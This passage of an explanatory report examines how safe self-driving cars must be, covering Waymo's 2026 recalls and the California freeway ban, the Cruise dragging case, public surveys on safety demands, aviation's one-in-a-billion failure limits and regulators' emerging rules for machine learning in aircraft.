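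Flooding led to another recall. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo on a 40 mph road detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and drove in. That day, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, and it later recalled all 3,791 of them, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). One car's mistake had revealed a fault they all shared. The restrictions did not fully solve the problem. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

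Fleets can also fail by stopping. The Wuhan shutdown left at least 100 robotaxis standing in the road, according to Engadget. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo's cars stalled at them. *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, from the news aggregator HeadTopics, reports that workers had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand and that one emergency vehicle was stuck for 40 minutes. If a patient in that vehicle had died, Waymo's crash rate would not have included the death, because no car had hit anyone.

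### The Cruise dragging case

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car ran the pedestrian over and stopped. It then tried to pull to the side of the road, dragging the pedestrian underneath. The company lost its California permits.

Koopman compares the car with a human driver at each stage. Before the first collision, it accelerated towards a person in a crosswalk, as did the human driver in the next lane. It recorded that driver hitting the pedestrian but did not react until the pedestrian landed in its lane. An inattentive person might also have reacted that late. The car could have stopped before the impact, but only by reacting faster than an alert human could. Then it lost track of the person underneath it and drove off, which in Koopman's view no reasonable driver would have done.

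Under the reasonable-driver test, the car's failure to stop in time might therefore be excusable, but the dragging would not be. Someone who asked only whether a human could have avoided the collision would overlook the dragging, which was the worst thing the car did.

However, Cruise is a poor example of conduct outweighing a good average. In the early San Francisco comparison, its driverless service had about four times the crash rate of Uber drivers, counting minor collisions, although the company claimed far fewer crashes than human ride-hail drivers had. Koopman also notes that much of the news coverage was about Cruise's lack of openness about the dragging. A regulator that can't trust a company's account of a crash has reason to stop its cars even if they drive well.

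### The 2026 freeway ban and recalls

Waymo's trouble with freeway closures began months before California's ban of 11 November 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers events up to June, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the later ones.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars in Phoenix pass ramp closure signs and enter construction zones |
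| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes; Waymo restricts freeway driving the next day |
| June | Waymo recalls 3,871 cars, updates their software and returns to freeways on the 25th |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
| 9 November | Three more |
| 11 November | California bars driverless Waymos from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls, each covering 4,488 cars |

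In May, the software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Waymo's June update was supposed to correct both problems. According to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026), cars still entered closed lanes on 9 November, three days after the company had also narrowed their operating conditions to keep them away from freeway closures.

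One of the November recalls covers closed freeway lanes, and the other covers hand signals from police officers directing traffic. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo had finished the hand-signal update on 6 November. On 30 November the company was still working on a permanent fix for closed lanes and was keeping its driverless service off freeways nationwide. California will lift its ban only after Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

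Potter notes that California tightened the rules despite Waymo's record. But Waymo hadn't published a freeway average, so the state was not overruling a good one. The state let the cars keep running where they had a strong record and removed them from roads where they kept making the same dangerous mistake, much like the regulator in the cyclist example.

### Whether stopping a fleet costs lives

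Supporters of early release reply that people die while regulators wait for something better. According to Waymo's published figures, its cars have 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers, and early in 2026 they were driving about 4 million miles a week. At those rates, having human drivers cover the same miles would lead to about 12 more injury crashes a week.

3.1 × 4 = 12.4 injury crashes per week

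If people drove those miles instead, each week of a complete shutdown would cause about 12 extra injury crashes, including nearly one serious crash. With the most pessimistic adjustments to Waymo's figures, there would still be about four extra injury crashes a week. This is a strong reason not to shut down the whole fleet over a fault that affects a small part of its driving. It does not apply to a fleet whose average safety record is poor, as Cruise's may have been.

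The harm from the freeway ban is much harder to estimate. Some passengers will take a slower Waymo ride on surface streets, and others will ride with a human driver on the freeway. The ban increases deaths only if Waymo would have prevented more deaths in freeway crashes than it would have caused among construction workers.

Suppose Waymo drives 20 million freeway miles a year, human drivers would cause 0.1 deaths over that distance, and Waymo prevents 80 percent of them. Its cars entered closed lanes 11 times in 40 days, a rate of about 100 a year.

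0.1 × 0.8 ÷ 100 = 0.0008, or one death in 1,250 entries

If more than one entry in 1,250 killed a worker, the ban would save lives. The 11 entries without a collision are far too few to show whether the rate is that high, since they rule out only rates of hitting someone above about one in four. The assumed mileage and death rates could also be wrong by a wide margin.

Waymo could provide better evidence by publishing its freeway mileage and crashes, which would replace the invented figures. It could also report how many closures its cars encountered and how many they entered, for comparison with human drivers at the same closures. Its sensors record how fast each car was going and how close it came to workers, so engineers could estimate the chance of a death before one happens. Regulators would also need to know how former freeway passengers now travel. Until this evidence is available,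 California is relying on a judgement that a car that repeatedly drives into closed lanes will eventually encounter a worker there.

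## How safe people say self-driving cars must be

Regulators could also ask the public how safe self-driving cars must be. Most people who answer such surveys want the cars to be clearly safer than human drivers, often several times safer.

Surveys can show what risk people will accept, but not whether that risk is acceptable. People may accept a risk because they underestimate it, in which case they haven't agreed to the actual risk. In a survey of 1,000 British people in December 2024, the consultancy DG Cities asked how many people were killed or seriously injured on the country's roads in 2023. Suraci reports in *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* that the average guess was 11,402. The official figure was 29,711.

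### Voluntary and involuntary risk

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at UCLA, tried to work out how much risk is acceptable from the risks people already tolerate. He compared the deaths from various activities with their benefits, assuming that society had found roughly the right balance for established technologies. He concluded that, for the same benefit, people accept about a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them, such as electricity generation.

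Later researchers asked people directly, and the answers cast doubt on Starr's assumption. *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, by Liu, Wang and Vincent, reports that people wanted the risk from motor vehicles to be five to eight times lower. They tolerated the existing risk because they needed cars. The psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein found that whether people choose a risk is only one of the things that affect how strict they are about it. People are stricter about risks that are new, that they can't control or that could kill many at once, and imposed risks often have these features.

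Robotaxis help test these explanations because passengers choose to ride but cannot control the car, which is unfamiliar to them. If choice mattered most, passengers should be lenient about safety, but in surveys they are strict. This favours the later work's explanation, which is based on control and familiarity.

Cole and Withey (1981) doubted in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions* that anyone could identify a "socially acceptable" threshold. Researchers have since tried to find one for self-driving cars.

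### Four to five times as safe

*How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) surveyed 499 people in China. One group rated the risks of human driving and the other the risks of self-driving cars. Each person saw a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, and said how easy each was to accept. The researchers then found the levels of risk that equal shares of the two groups would accept. The survey didn't ask how many times safer self-driving cars should be, so respondents couldn't simply pick an impressive number.

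Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea. Half of the respondents would accept one death a year per 100,000 people from human drivers, but only 0.22 from self-driving cars.

1.0 ÷ 0.22 ≈ 4.5 times as safe

The table gives the average ratio across different levels of acceptance.

| Harm | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage only | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Injury | 4.0 | 2.4 |
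| Death | 5.5 | 4.7 |

A car that is four to five times as safe causes 75 to 80 percent less harm. Waymo's 82 percent reduction in injury crashes would meet that demand, but nobody has shown a similar reduction in deaths.

The surveys also produced a much stricter standard, which Liu and colleagues call "broadly acceptable". Half of the Chinese respondents would accept self-driving cars only if they caused about 1/376 of the country's current road deaths. But by the same method, half would accept human driving only at about 1/90 of the current death rate, and people in China still drive, so these answers reflect what people would like more than what they require before using the roads. The ratio between the self-driving and human-driving figures is more believable, because any trouble people have with very small numbers should affect both.

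In two further experiments, Liu, Wang and Vincent asked 292 Chinese and 273 Korean students to imagine a taxi, either self-driving or with a human driver, that was as safe as human drivers are on average. The Koreans rated their willingness to ride at 6.1 out of 10 with a human driver and 4.6 in a self-driving taxi. They also found the self-driving taxi's risk less acceptable, and lower trust explained this better than fear did. When the researchers told another 120 Koreans that the self-driving taxi was five times as safe, its ratings for willingness to ride and acceptability of risk were close to the human driver's, but people still found it more frightening.

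The students may have trusted the equally safe car less because they doubted that it was equally safe, so their lower trust was not necessarily irrational. Someone who suspects that a claimed safety record is overstated has a reason to ask for a safety margin.

### Drivers who think they are better than average

A self-driving car that is safer than the average driver would not make someone safer if they already drive more safely than the car, and most drivers think they do. *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?* (Nees, 2019) reports an online survey of American drivers. Most wanted a self-driving car to be safer than they thought they were themselves before they would feel reasonably safe in one, buy one or allow them on public roads.

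*How safe is safe enough? Psychological mechanisms underlying extreme safety demands for self-driving cars* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports the largest set of studies, with 4,566 participants in all. In the first study, 1,745 Americans estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and the median answer was 66 percent. Only 11 percent said they would ride in a self-driving car that was 10 percent safer than the average driver, the level at which RAND's model favoured early release.

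The 66 percent figure is possible. If the worst tenth of drivers caused 70 percent of accidents, the other nine-tenths could truthfully say that two-thirds of accidents would disappear if everyone drove like them. The second study, with 896 people, avoids this problem by asking people how they rank among drivers. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76 percent of drivers, although only half of drivers can be in the safer half.

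In both studies, people who rated their own driving higher also demanded safer cars. In the third study, Shariff and colleagues tested whether correcting people's self-image would lower this demand. They told about half of 1,925 online participants that most people overrate themselves, including as drivers. These participants ranked themselves 12 percentile points lower than the other participants ranked themselves, and became less demanding about a human ride-share driver. Their demands on a self-driving car did not change significantly. Across the whole study, participants on average wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79 percent of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68 percent.

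Overconfidence therefore seems to explain only part of the demand. The rest could reflect an aversion to machines, or differences between machines and human drivers that people have good reason to care about.

### Blame for the same crash

Liu, Wang and Vincent cite earlier research in which people judged a self-driving car's crash to be more severe and less acceptable than an equivalent crash involving a conventional car. They also cite Awad and colleagues, who found that when a driver and an automated car both make mistakes, people blame the driver more than the car. These results don't conflict, because a robotaxi has no driver to blame.

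One explanation is that people feel betrayed when something meant to protect them causes harm. Shariff and colleagues describe experiments by Koehler and Gershoff in which people awarded larger punitive damages for a fire caused by a smoke alarm than for one caused by a refrigerator. Participants also chose a vaccine with a 2 percent chance of not working over one with a 1 percent chance of not working and a 0.01 percent chance of causing harm. Among 10,000 people, the vaccine they chose would leave 200 unprotected, while the other would leave 100 unprotected and harm one.

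A company that advertises its cars as lifesavers may face the same reaction when one of them kills someone. Koopman expects people to judge each crash by whether they think they would have avoided it themselves. This resembles the reasonable-driver test, except that people reading about the crash in the news compare the car with themselves, and they probably overrate their own driving.

### What British people want from the cars

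In the DG Cities survey, willingness to use a self-driving car depended heavily on how it compared with a competent and careful driver.

| Safety of the car | Willing to use it |
|---|---|
| Slightly less safe | 3.7% |
| As safe | 36.8% |
| Slightly safer | 56.5% |
| Much safer | About 75% |

Support for widespread use of self-driving cars rose from under half to nearly three-quarters if the cars would cut deaths and serious injuries by 5 percent, according to another DG Cities result reported in TransportXtra's *Public has safety concerns over advanced driver assistance systems*. This is far less than the fourfold improvement that Liu and colleagues found. The questions were different, and a person may welcome a small national improvement and still want a wide margin before getting into the car.

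The British government also commissioned six workshops in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, with separate sessions for drivers and non-drivers. The 84 participants questioned experts and sorted driving scenarios. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports that the share who called "careful and competent" a reasonable benchmark for self-driving cars rose from 37.9 percent before the workshops to 72.6 percent afterwards. People accepted the benchmark only once they understood, partly from a graph, that it was higher than the average driver's standard.

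The sample was small and unrepresentative, and the participants may have endorsed a higher standard than the government proposed. The graph presented careful and competent driving as a "golden standard", and the researchers recommend explaining it as the standard of "the very best drivers". The government's proposed standard is lower, and a sober, attentive driver of ordinary skill might meet it without being among the very best.

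When asked which evidence they would trust most, 35 of the 84 participants chose independent certification or audits, 16 chose real crash and injury data, and 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent driver.

### Whether experience changes the demand

People who have ridden in driverless cars are much more comfortable with them. *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) reports a February Pew survey of 5,119 American adults, in which 40 percent of those who had taken a ride would be very or extremely comfortable riding in one, compared with 5 percent of everyone else. But people who already liked the idea were probably more likely to try it. Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026) describes a Cox Automotive survey in which 83 percent of riders said their view had improved after a ride. This is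 better evidence that riders' views changed, though it relies on their memory of what they thought before.

San Francisco has had robotaxis for longer than most cities. Support there rose from 44 percent in 2023 to 67 percent in July 2025, according to *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025) by GrowSF, a political group with technology-industry backing. A later newspaper poll also found more approval than opposition, with 42 percent of 1,077 voters calling self-driving cars a good thing and 18 percent negative (Mass Transit, *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars*). The Cruise crash evidently did not turn the city against robotaxis for good, though Koopman's account might have led one to expect that it would.

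Seeing driverless cars on the street does not always convince people that they are safe. The USC Schaeffer Institute's *What Angelenos Think About Driverless Cars and AI's Threat to Hollywood Jobs* (2026) surveyed 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates. Only 9 percent considered driverless taxis safe from accidents, the lowest share for any form of transport, although the difference from Uber and Lyft was not statistically significant. Five percent had used a driverless taxi in the past year.

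These polls measure comfort and approval, so they can't show whether people now require less safety. Someone in San Francisco may still want a car to be several times safer than a human driver, and now believe that Waymo's cars meet that standard. In the GrowSF poll, 30 percent of respondents gave safer driving as a reason for their support, according to The San Francisco Standard's *How San Francisco became Waymo-pilled* (2025). To find out whether people's standards have changed, researchers would have to ask the same people for their minimum standard before and after a few months of rides.

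### Whether public demands should set the target

Some researchers consider the stricter demands a bias that leads to more deaths. *Risk Within Reason* argues that society overreacts to risks from new technologies and to harm caused by action rather than inaction, while neglecting familiar risks such as driving. Shariff and colleagues warn policymakers not to adopt the public's more irrational biases, because people who refuse a safer car continue to rely on more dangerous human drivers. Defenders of the demands reply that a machine differs from a human driver in important ways, including consent, control and accountability.

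Most of the surveys ask about riding in the cars, but passengers need a regulator's protection least because they can refuse to ride. In a Toronto poll reported in Head Topics' *Poll: 64% of Torontonians back Waymo testing with human driver*, 71 percent of respondents would choose a human driver over a Waymo if price and waiting time were equal, and they can do so without any rule. Arguments about how safe the cars must be are better tested on someone who walks to work and never chose to share the road with robotaxis.

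Suppose human drivers injure ten pedestrians a year on the streets where a person walks, and robotaxis doing the same driving would injure five. A regulator who required robotaxis to be five times as safe as human drivers would keep them off those streets, and five more pedestrians would be injured each year than if they were allowed. The person's opinion of their own driving is irrelevant, because the robotaxis would replace other drivers.

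The strict rule could still protect pedestrians if it made the company improve faster. If the cars took one year to reach a rate of two injuries a year under the rule, but five years without it, the rule would lead to fewer injuries over those five years.

with the rule: 10 + 4 × 2 = 18 injuries

without the rule: 5 × 5 = 25 injuries

Kalra and Groves expected the opposite, that cars would improve faster if more of them were on the road. The argument that the demand is a harmful bias depends on their being right, or at least on the rule not speeding up improvement much.

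Pedestrians never consented to the risk from human drivers either, so their lack of consent is a weak reason to demand a fivefold improvement from self-driving cars. It is a better reason for a rule against transferring risk to pedestrians, which Waymo's cars easily meet in the places where they have a record. Yet 45 percent of the Toronto respondents expected driverless cars to make streets more dangerous for people walking or cycling, and only 19 percent expected them to make streets safer. Toronto's winters and streetcars may justify some doubt, which local testing can resolve better than a poll.

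Control matters mostly to passengers, who give up the chance to brake or steer. Pedestrians never controlled the car, though they can make eye contact with a driver before stepping out. People in the British workshops wanted self-driving cars to read body language and signal clearly to others on the road. A regulator could require both abilities directly, and a lower crash rate would be a poor substitute for them.

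Accountability is the strongest of the three arguments. A driver who hits a pedestrian may lose their licence or go to prison, but a robotaxi can't, and its maker may control the evidence. FOX 7 Austin's *Poll: Texans support autonomous vehicles, but want stronger safety standards* covers a survey by an autonomous-vehicle safety group in three Texas cities. At least 80 percent of respondents wanted companies to report every collision to the government, and at least 72 percent wanted mandatory fines when the technology malfunctions. These measures would help an injured pedestrian however safe the fleet was on average. They would also make the company's crash figures easier to believe, so there would be less reason to ask for a wide safety margin.

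## Aviation's fixed failure limits

Regulators can also set an absolute target, without asking what the public would accept. The best-known example is in aviation, where the limit for the most dangerous failures on large airliners has been one per billion flight hours for about half a century.

### Severity classes

The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), pairs each degree of harm with a probability. Its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sorts failure conditions into five classes. A failure condition is the effect of one or more failures on the aircraft and the people in or near it.

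| Class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | The entertainment screens stop working | None |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

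Each step from minor to catastrophic makes the limit 100 times stricter. A failure's class depends on the circumstances as well as on what breaks. Vincent (2021), in *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments*, gives the example of losing all cockpit displays, which is catastrophic when the crew is flying on instruments. The same loss would be less serious on a clear day, when the pilots could look out of the window.

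Engineers calculate the probability of a condition by predicting how often it will occur over the life of every aircraft of the type, then dividing by the fleet's total flight hours. For example, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours would total 60 million flight hours.

60 million hours × 10⁻⁹ = 0.06

A condition at the catastrophic limit would have about a 6 percent chance of occurring at least once in the life of that fleet. This fits the FAA's wording, which is that the condition is not expected to occur on any aircraft of the type.

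The FAA may accept a calculated result of three in a billion, because data on component failure rates are imprecise. But a good result is not enough by itself. A single failure must not be able to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, and a calculation carries little weight if experience shows that the condition can happen.

### Where one in a billion came from

Before the 1950s, aircraft systems were simple and mostly separate, so regulators could prescribe parts in detail. Vincent quotes an early rule that required guards on chain sprockets to keep the chain from jamming. Automatic landing systems, which arrived in the early 1960s, had too many connections to judge their safety part by part. Regulators began to set a level of safety and leave the designer to prove that the system reached it.

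The numbers come from Britain's work on Concorde and the British rules that followed. According to the FAA's history, the British authority reasoned roughly as follows.

1. Airliners had about one severe accident per million flight hours, from all causes.
2. Aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, so all the systems together should cause no more than one in ten million hours.
3. An aircraft has at most 100 failure conditions that could destroy it, and each gets an equal share.

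10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

Only the accident rate was based on recorded events, and it was a round number. The tenth was a rough estimate. The authority assumed a hundred conditions because adding up every hazard on Concorde had proved impractical, and it gave them equal shares for convenience. If it had assumed 1,000 conditions, the limit would now be one in ten billion.

Vincent starts from a different rate, about four accidents per million hours in the 1970s. A tenth of that is four in ten million, and on this account regulators chose one in ten million because a new standard should improve safety. The two accounts start from accident rates that differ by a factor of four but both end at one in a billion, so the data evidently did not determine the result very closely.

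The FAA has kept the values because aircraft designed to them have had an acceptable record, which is a better justification than the original arithmetic. It also says the values are not accident-rate goals. The limit is absolute now, but it began as a relative target. British officials set out to ensure that new equipment would not worsen the accident record of aircraft with human crews, then stopped updating the comparison.

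### Flying and driving in the same unit

Road statistics usually count deaths per mile, so comparing them with the aviation limit requires assuming an average speed. At 30 miles an hour, the 2025 American rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles converts as follows.

1.10 × 10⁻⁸ per mile × 30 miles per hour = 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

That is one death in about three million hours of driving, or 330 times the aviation limit. But the limit applies to one failure condition on an aircraft, while the road figure covers all road deaths.

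| What the rate counts | Per hour |
|---|---|
| Severe airliner accidents from all causes, early British estimate | 10⁻⁶ |
| American road deaths, per hour of driving | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Deaths from automated vehicles, the European Commission's suggested limit | 10⁻⁷ |
| Severe accidents from all of an airliner's systems, British goal | 10⁻⁷ |
| One catastrophic failure condition | 10⁻⁹ |

The goal for all of an airliner's systems is closer to a whole car's death rate, but it counts accidents, each of which may kill everyone on board, so it is fairer to compare the risk to each person. If every such accident killed everyone on board, the goal would allow each passenger a risk of one in ten million per hour from system failures. If American cars carry 1.5 people on average, the risk to each is about 2.2 in ten million per hour, or slightly less because some of the dead are pedestrians. The goal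 for aircraft systems therefore allows nearly half the hourly risk of riding in a car.

Vincent prefers to measure risk per hour because the time people spend exposed to a risk relates best to their lives. Per mile, the same goal allows an airliner flying at 500 miles an hour about a thirty-seventh of the car passenger's risk.

Even this comparison is between a design goal for equipment and deaths that include those caused by drunk drivers and bad weather. The closest equivalent to one aircraft function is one dangerous situation for a car, such as the partly blocked lane for which BMW's engineers allowed one death in a billion hours. A car could meet that limit in every situation on their list and still have a much higher total death rate.

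### Redundant channels and common causes

Critical aircraft equipment usually has backups, so engineers must calculate the chance that the backups fail too. One method is a fault tree, a diagram that starts with the catastrophe and works down to the failures that could cause it. Engineers multiply the probabilities of independent failures that must happen together, and add the probabilities of rare failures when any one of them would be enough.

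Suppose an aircraft has three flight computers, any one of which can control it, and each fails once in 10,000 hours. On a one-hour flight, the chance of losing all three is one in a trillion if the failures are independent.

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻¹²

This is a thousand times better than the limit. But suppose all three computers get their power through the same box, which fails once in ten million hours. The aircraft is now lost if all three computers fail separately or if the box fails.

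10⁻¹² + 10⁻⁷ ≈ 10⁻⁷

The box accounts for almost all the risk, and the total is 100 times the limit. A fourth computer would reduce the first number to 10⁻¹⁶ but barely change the total, so the designer has to give the computers separate power supplies.

A much more reliable box would not satisfy the FAA either, because the agency does not allow any single failure to be catastrophic, however improbable. It also treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Engineers therefore check whether channels have parts so close together that one leaking pipe could soak two computers. They also work out what a bird strike, burst tyre or lightning bolt could damage at once, and whether one mistake in design or maintenance could affect every channel.

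Backups can also fail without anyone noticing. If two of the three computers are spares that mechanics test only every 1,000 hours, each spare has a nearly 10 percent chance of having failed by the time of its next test.

10⁻⁴ × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶

The chance of losing all three in the next hour is then about one in a million, a million times higher than when the spares are known to work. The FAA acknowledged in *System Safety Assessments* (2024) that its existing rules did not prevent it from approving an aircraft in which a hidden failure and one more could cause a catastrophe. Makers of new designs must now eliminate such hidden failures where practical and limit the rest. A common way to limit them is to check the part often enough that the chance of an unnoticed failure is at most one in 1,000. If one further failure would then be catastrophic, that failure is allowed only about once in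 a million hours.

### Why software gets a level instead of a failure rate

The three computers could also share a programming error. Such an error produces the same wrong result every time a particular input triggers it, so identical copies of the software fail together. Writing a different program for each computer may not prevent this, because the programmers may make the same mistake, as Butler and Finelli pointed out.

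Engineers cannot put a reliable failure rate for such errors into the fault tree. They can test every state of a simple device, but the FAA notes that a complex system may have too many states to test or even to list. Flight testing cannot confirm the catastrophic limit either, because that would take three billion hours without a failure.

Regulators require more careful development of aircraft software when an error could do more harm. DO-178C, the standard that American and European authorities accept for this software, assigns Level A to software whose failure could contribute to a catastrophe. Level B is for hazardous conditions, Level C for major ones, Level D for minor ones and Level E for those with no effect on safety.

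Suppose a program lets the brake panels on the wings open only if the wheels are on the ground and the throttle is at idle. At Level C, the tests must run every line of the code. At Level B, they must also include a case where the program lets the panels open and one where it keeps them closed. At Level A, they must also show that each of the two conditions can change the result by itself. Engineers must also trace the code to written requirements, which helps them find code that no requirement calls for.

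The level describes how thoroughly people looked for errors and does not predict how often the software will fail. A Level A program could still contain a fatal error if a requirement was wrong. The FAA says its probabilities apply only to "statistically controllable" hazards, which are mostly failures of physical parts. It also considers it infeasible to assign a probability to pilots' errors. The one-in-a-billion limit therefore applies only to the risk that engineers can calculate, and regulators handle the rest by other means.

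### How automatic landing meets the limit

An airliner that lands itself in thick fog has to meet the limit during the most dangerous part of the flight. The analysis normally treats the weather for which the system is designed as certain, so the manufacturer can't reduce the calculated risk by arguing that fog is rare. For a danger that lasts half a minute, the limit is one in a billion per landing, and the risk can't be averaged over a ten-hour flight.

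Suppose that losing the autopilot would be catastrophic only in the last 30 seconds and that one autopilot fails once in 10,000 hours.

10⁻⁴ × 30 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 8 × 10⁻⁷ per landing

A single autopilot would fail about 800 times as often as the limit allows, and the rule against single failures would exclude it anyway. If two independent autopilots were both working at the start of the approach, both would fail in fewer than one in a trillion landings.

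Airliners land in the lowest visibility under standards called Category III. According to The Air Current, these require double or triple redundancy in the autopilots, navigation equipment and radar altimeters, which measure height above the ground. The airport also needs suitable guidance equipment. The manufacturer has to analyse failures and also show that a fully working system lands in the right part of the runway in gusts and crosswinds. It can show this using many simulated landings, checked against real ones.

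An automatic landing system follows a guidance signal to a runway that controllers keep clear. Self-driving cars lack most of this help and have to recognise hazards such as a child behind a parked car.

### Garmin's emergency landing system

Garmin, an American maker of aircraft electronics, sells a cheaper system called Autoland for small aircraft and business jets. It takes over when the pilot can't fly, chooses an airport and lands there without human help. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* describes three ways it can start. A passenger or a sick pilot can press a button. The system can also start itself after it detects erratic flying, or after an emergency descent, if the pilot doesn't respond. It then broadcasts a Mayday call and announces where it will land.

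Autoland did not have to meet the reliability standards for Category III. Garmin executive Phil Straub told The Air Current that requiring a failure rate of one in a billion would have put the system out of reach of much of its market. Garmin argued that a plane that has lost its only pilot would probably crash without Autoland, and regulators generally agreed. Neither Garmin nor the FAA has said which requirements regulators relaxed.

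Suppose, using invented numbers, that pilots become incapacitated once in a million hours and that the system then fails to land safely once in 100 attempts.

10⁻⁶ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁸ fatal outcomes per hour

Without the system, nearly every such emergency would be fatal, so the rate would be close to one in a million. The system's reliability is excellent for a last resort, but if healthy pilots used it on every flight, one landing in 100 would fail, which is far too many for routine use.

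Autoland's first real use was on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet over Colorado. The system engaged automatically. The pilots had put on oxygen masks and were conscious, but they left Autoland on because, their company said, the situation was complex. It landed the plane safely near Denver. The King Air's flight manual reserves Autoland for emergencies in which the pilot is incapacitated, and the system can't break off a bad landing and try again. The FAA said it was investigating, and Garmin is reconsidering some of its assumptions.

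According to *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026), more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland by October 2026, but this was still its only recorded real-world activation. One success in one attempt is weak evidence, since a system that failed in 19 emergencies out of 20 would still succeed on its first attempt 5 percent of the time. Garmin's test programme is better evidence. Twin & Turbine (2019) reported that the company had completed 800 flights with the system in one type of aircraft by spring 2019.

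Autoland appears not to use machine learning. Twin & Turbine describes engineers breaking a pilot's decisions into separate choices and ranking their priority in different circumstances. The Air Current calls the system deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same response, and reports that Garmin needed an explainable method for choosing an airport. Autoland's record therefore provides little evidence about whether a learned system could land an aircraft safely.

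### Why machine learning strains these rules

Aviation's method for certifying software assumes that people can write down what a program should do and trace each part of the code to that description. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain why this assumption fails for machine learning in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

Engineers can require a neural network to find the runway in a camera image taken from three kilometres away in rain, but nobody can write a requirement for every pattern of pixels that might be a runway. The network learns those patterns from examples and stores them in numerical weights. Engineers can't identify which weights handle wet asphalt, or check that no weight does something unwanted.

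The coverage tests used for ordinary software are also not useful for neural networks. In the wing-panel program, a line that no test has run is a sign that the tests are incomplete. In a neural network, every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single image can give 100 percent coverage and still reveal almost nothing about how the network handles snow.

Describing a system by the ways it can fail solves part of this problem, because a system can be complex inside and still fail in only a few ways. The FAA's example is equipment that predicts wind shear, a sudden change in wind. The equipment can give a false alert, mislead the crew or stop predicting. Engineers could list the runway detector's failures in the same way and give each a severity class, but they would still have to show that the severe failures are rare enough.

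Testing can show that a detector meets a reliability target only if the target is modest. If the detector made no mistakes on 30,000 independent test images, the zero-event rule would put its error rate below one in 10,000 with 95 percent confidence. That could be good enough for advice that a pilot can check. To show an error rate below one in a billion, the same method would need three billion images that represent the conditions in which the aircraft will fly. Using three detectors would not solve the problem if all were trained only on pictures of dry runways, because the lack of wet runways in the training data would be a common cause of failure.

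### What European and American regulators require

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules for AI on 10 November 2025, partly to carry out the EU's AI Act. EASA (2026) divides AI in aviation into four levels. At Level 0, the AI processes information without a link to a decision, and at Level 1 it assists people. At Level 2, it makes decisions or takes actions under human oversight, and at Level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

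The proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them, which correspond to Levels 1 and 2. It sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. Public comments closed in March 2026, and by September the agency had not published its responses. A second proposal will apply the standards to individual areas of aviation.

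EASA's guidance papers describe "learning assurance", which would shift part of the scrutiny from the code to the data and the training process. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, a developer must show that its data are accurate and cover the conditions in which the system will operate. It must test the trained model on separate data and quantify how well its performance will carry over to new situations. The model is trained before approval and does not keep learning in flight, and the developer must show that moving it onto the aircraft's computer has not changed its behaviour. Users and investigators also need explanations and recorded data.

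Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first refuse applications with machine learning in the most critical components (Levels A and B), and will accept only models trained in advance on labelled examples. In June 2026, EASA published a draft of its next guidance paper, which extends to AI at Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error. The draft prepares for future rules and does not mean that EASA would now let such a system fly an airliner.

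Manufacturers want one standard that both continents accept, as they have for ordinary software. A joint committee of EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, and SAE International is writing one, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026, but in late October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed it as a draft, due on 31 December. Supporting reports on practical uses and reinforcement learning were due to follow in mid-2027. The first edition will cover only Levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B, so it will exclude the functions subject to the one-in-a-billion limit.

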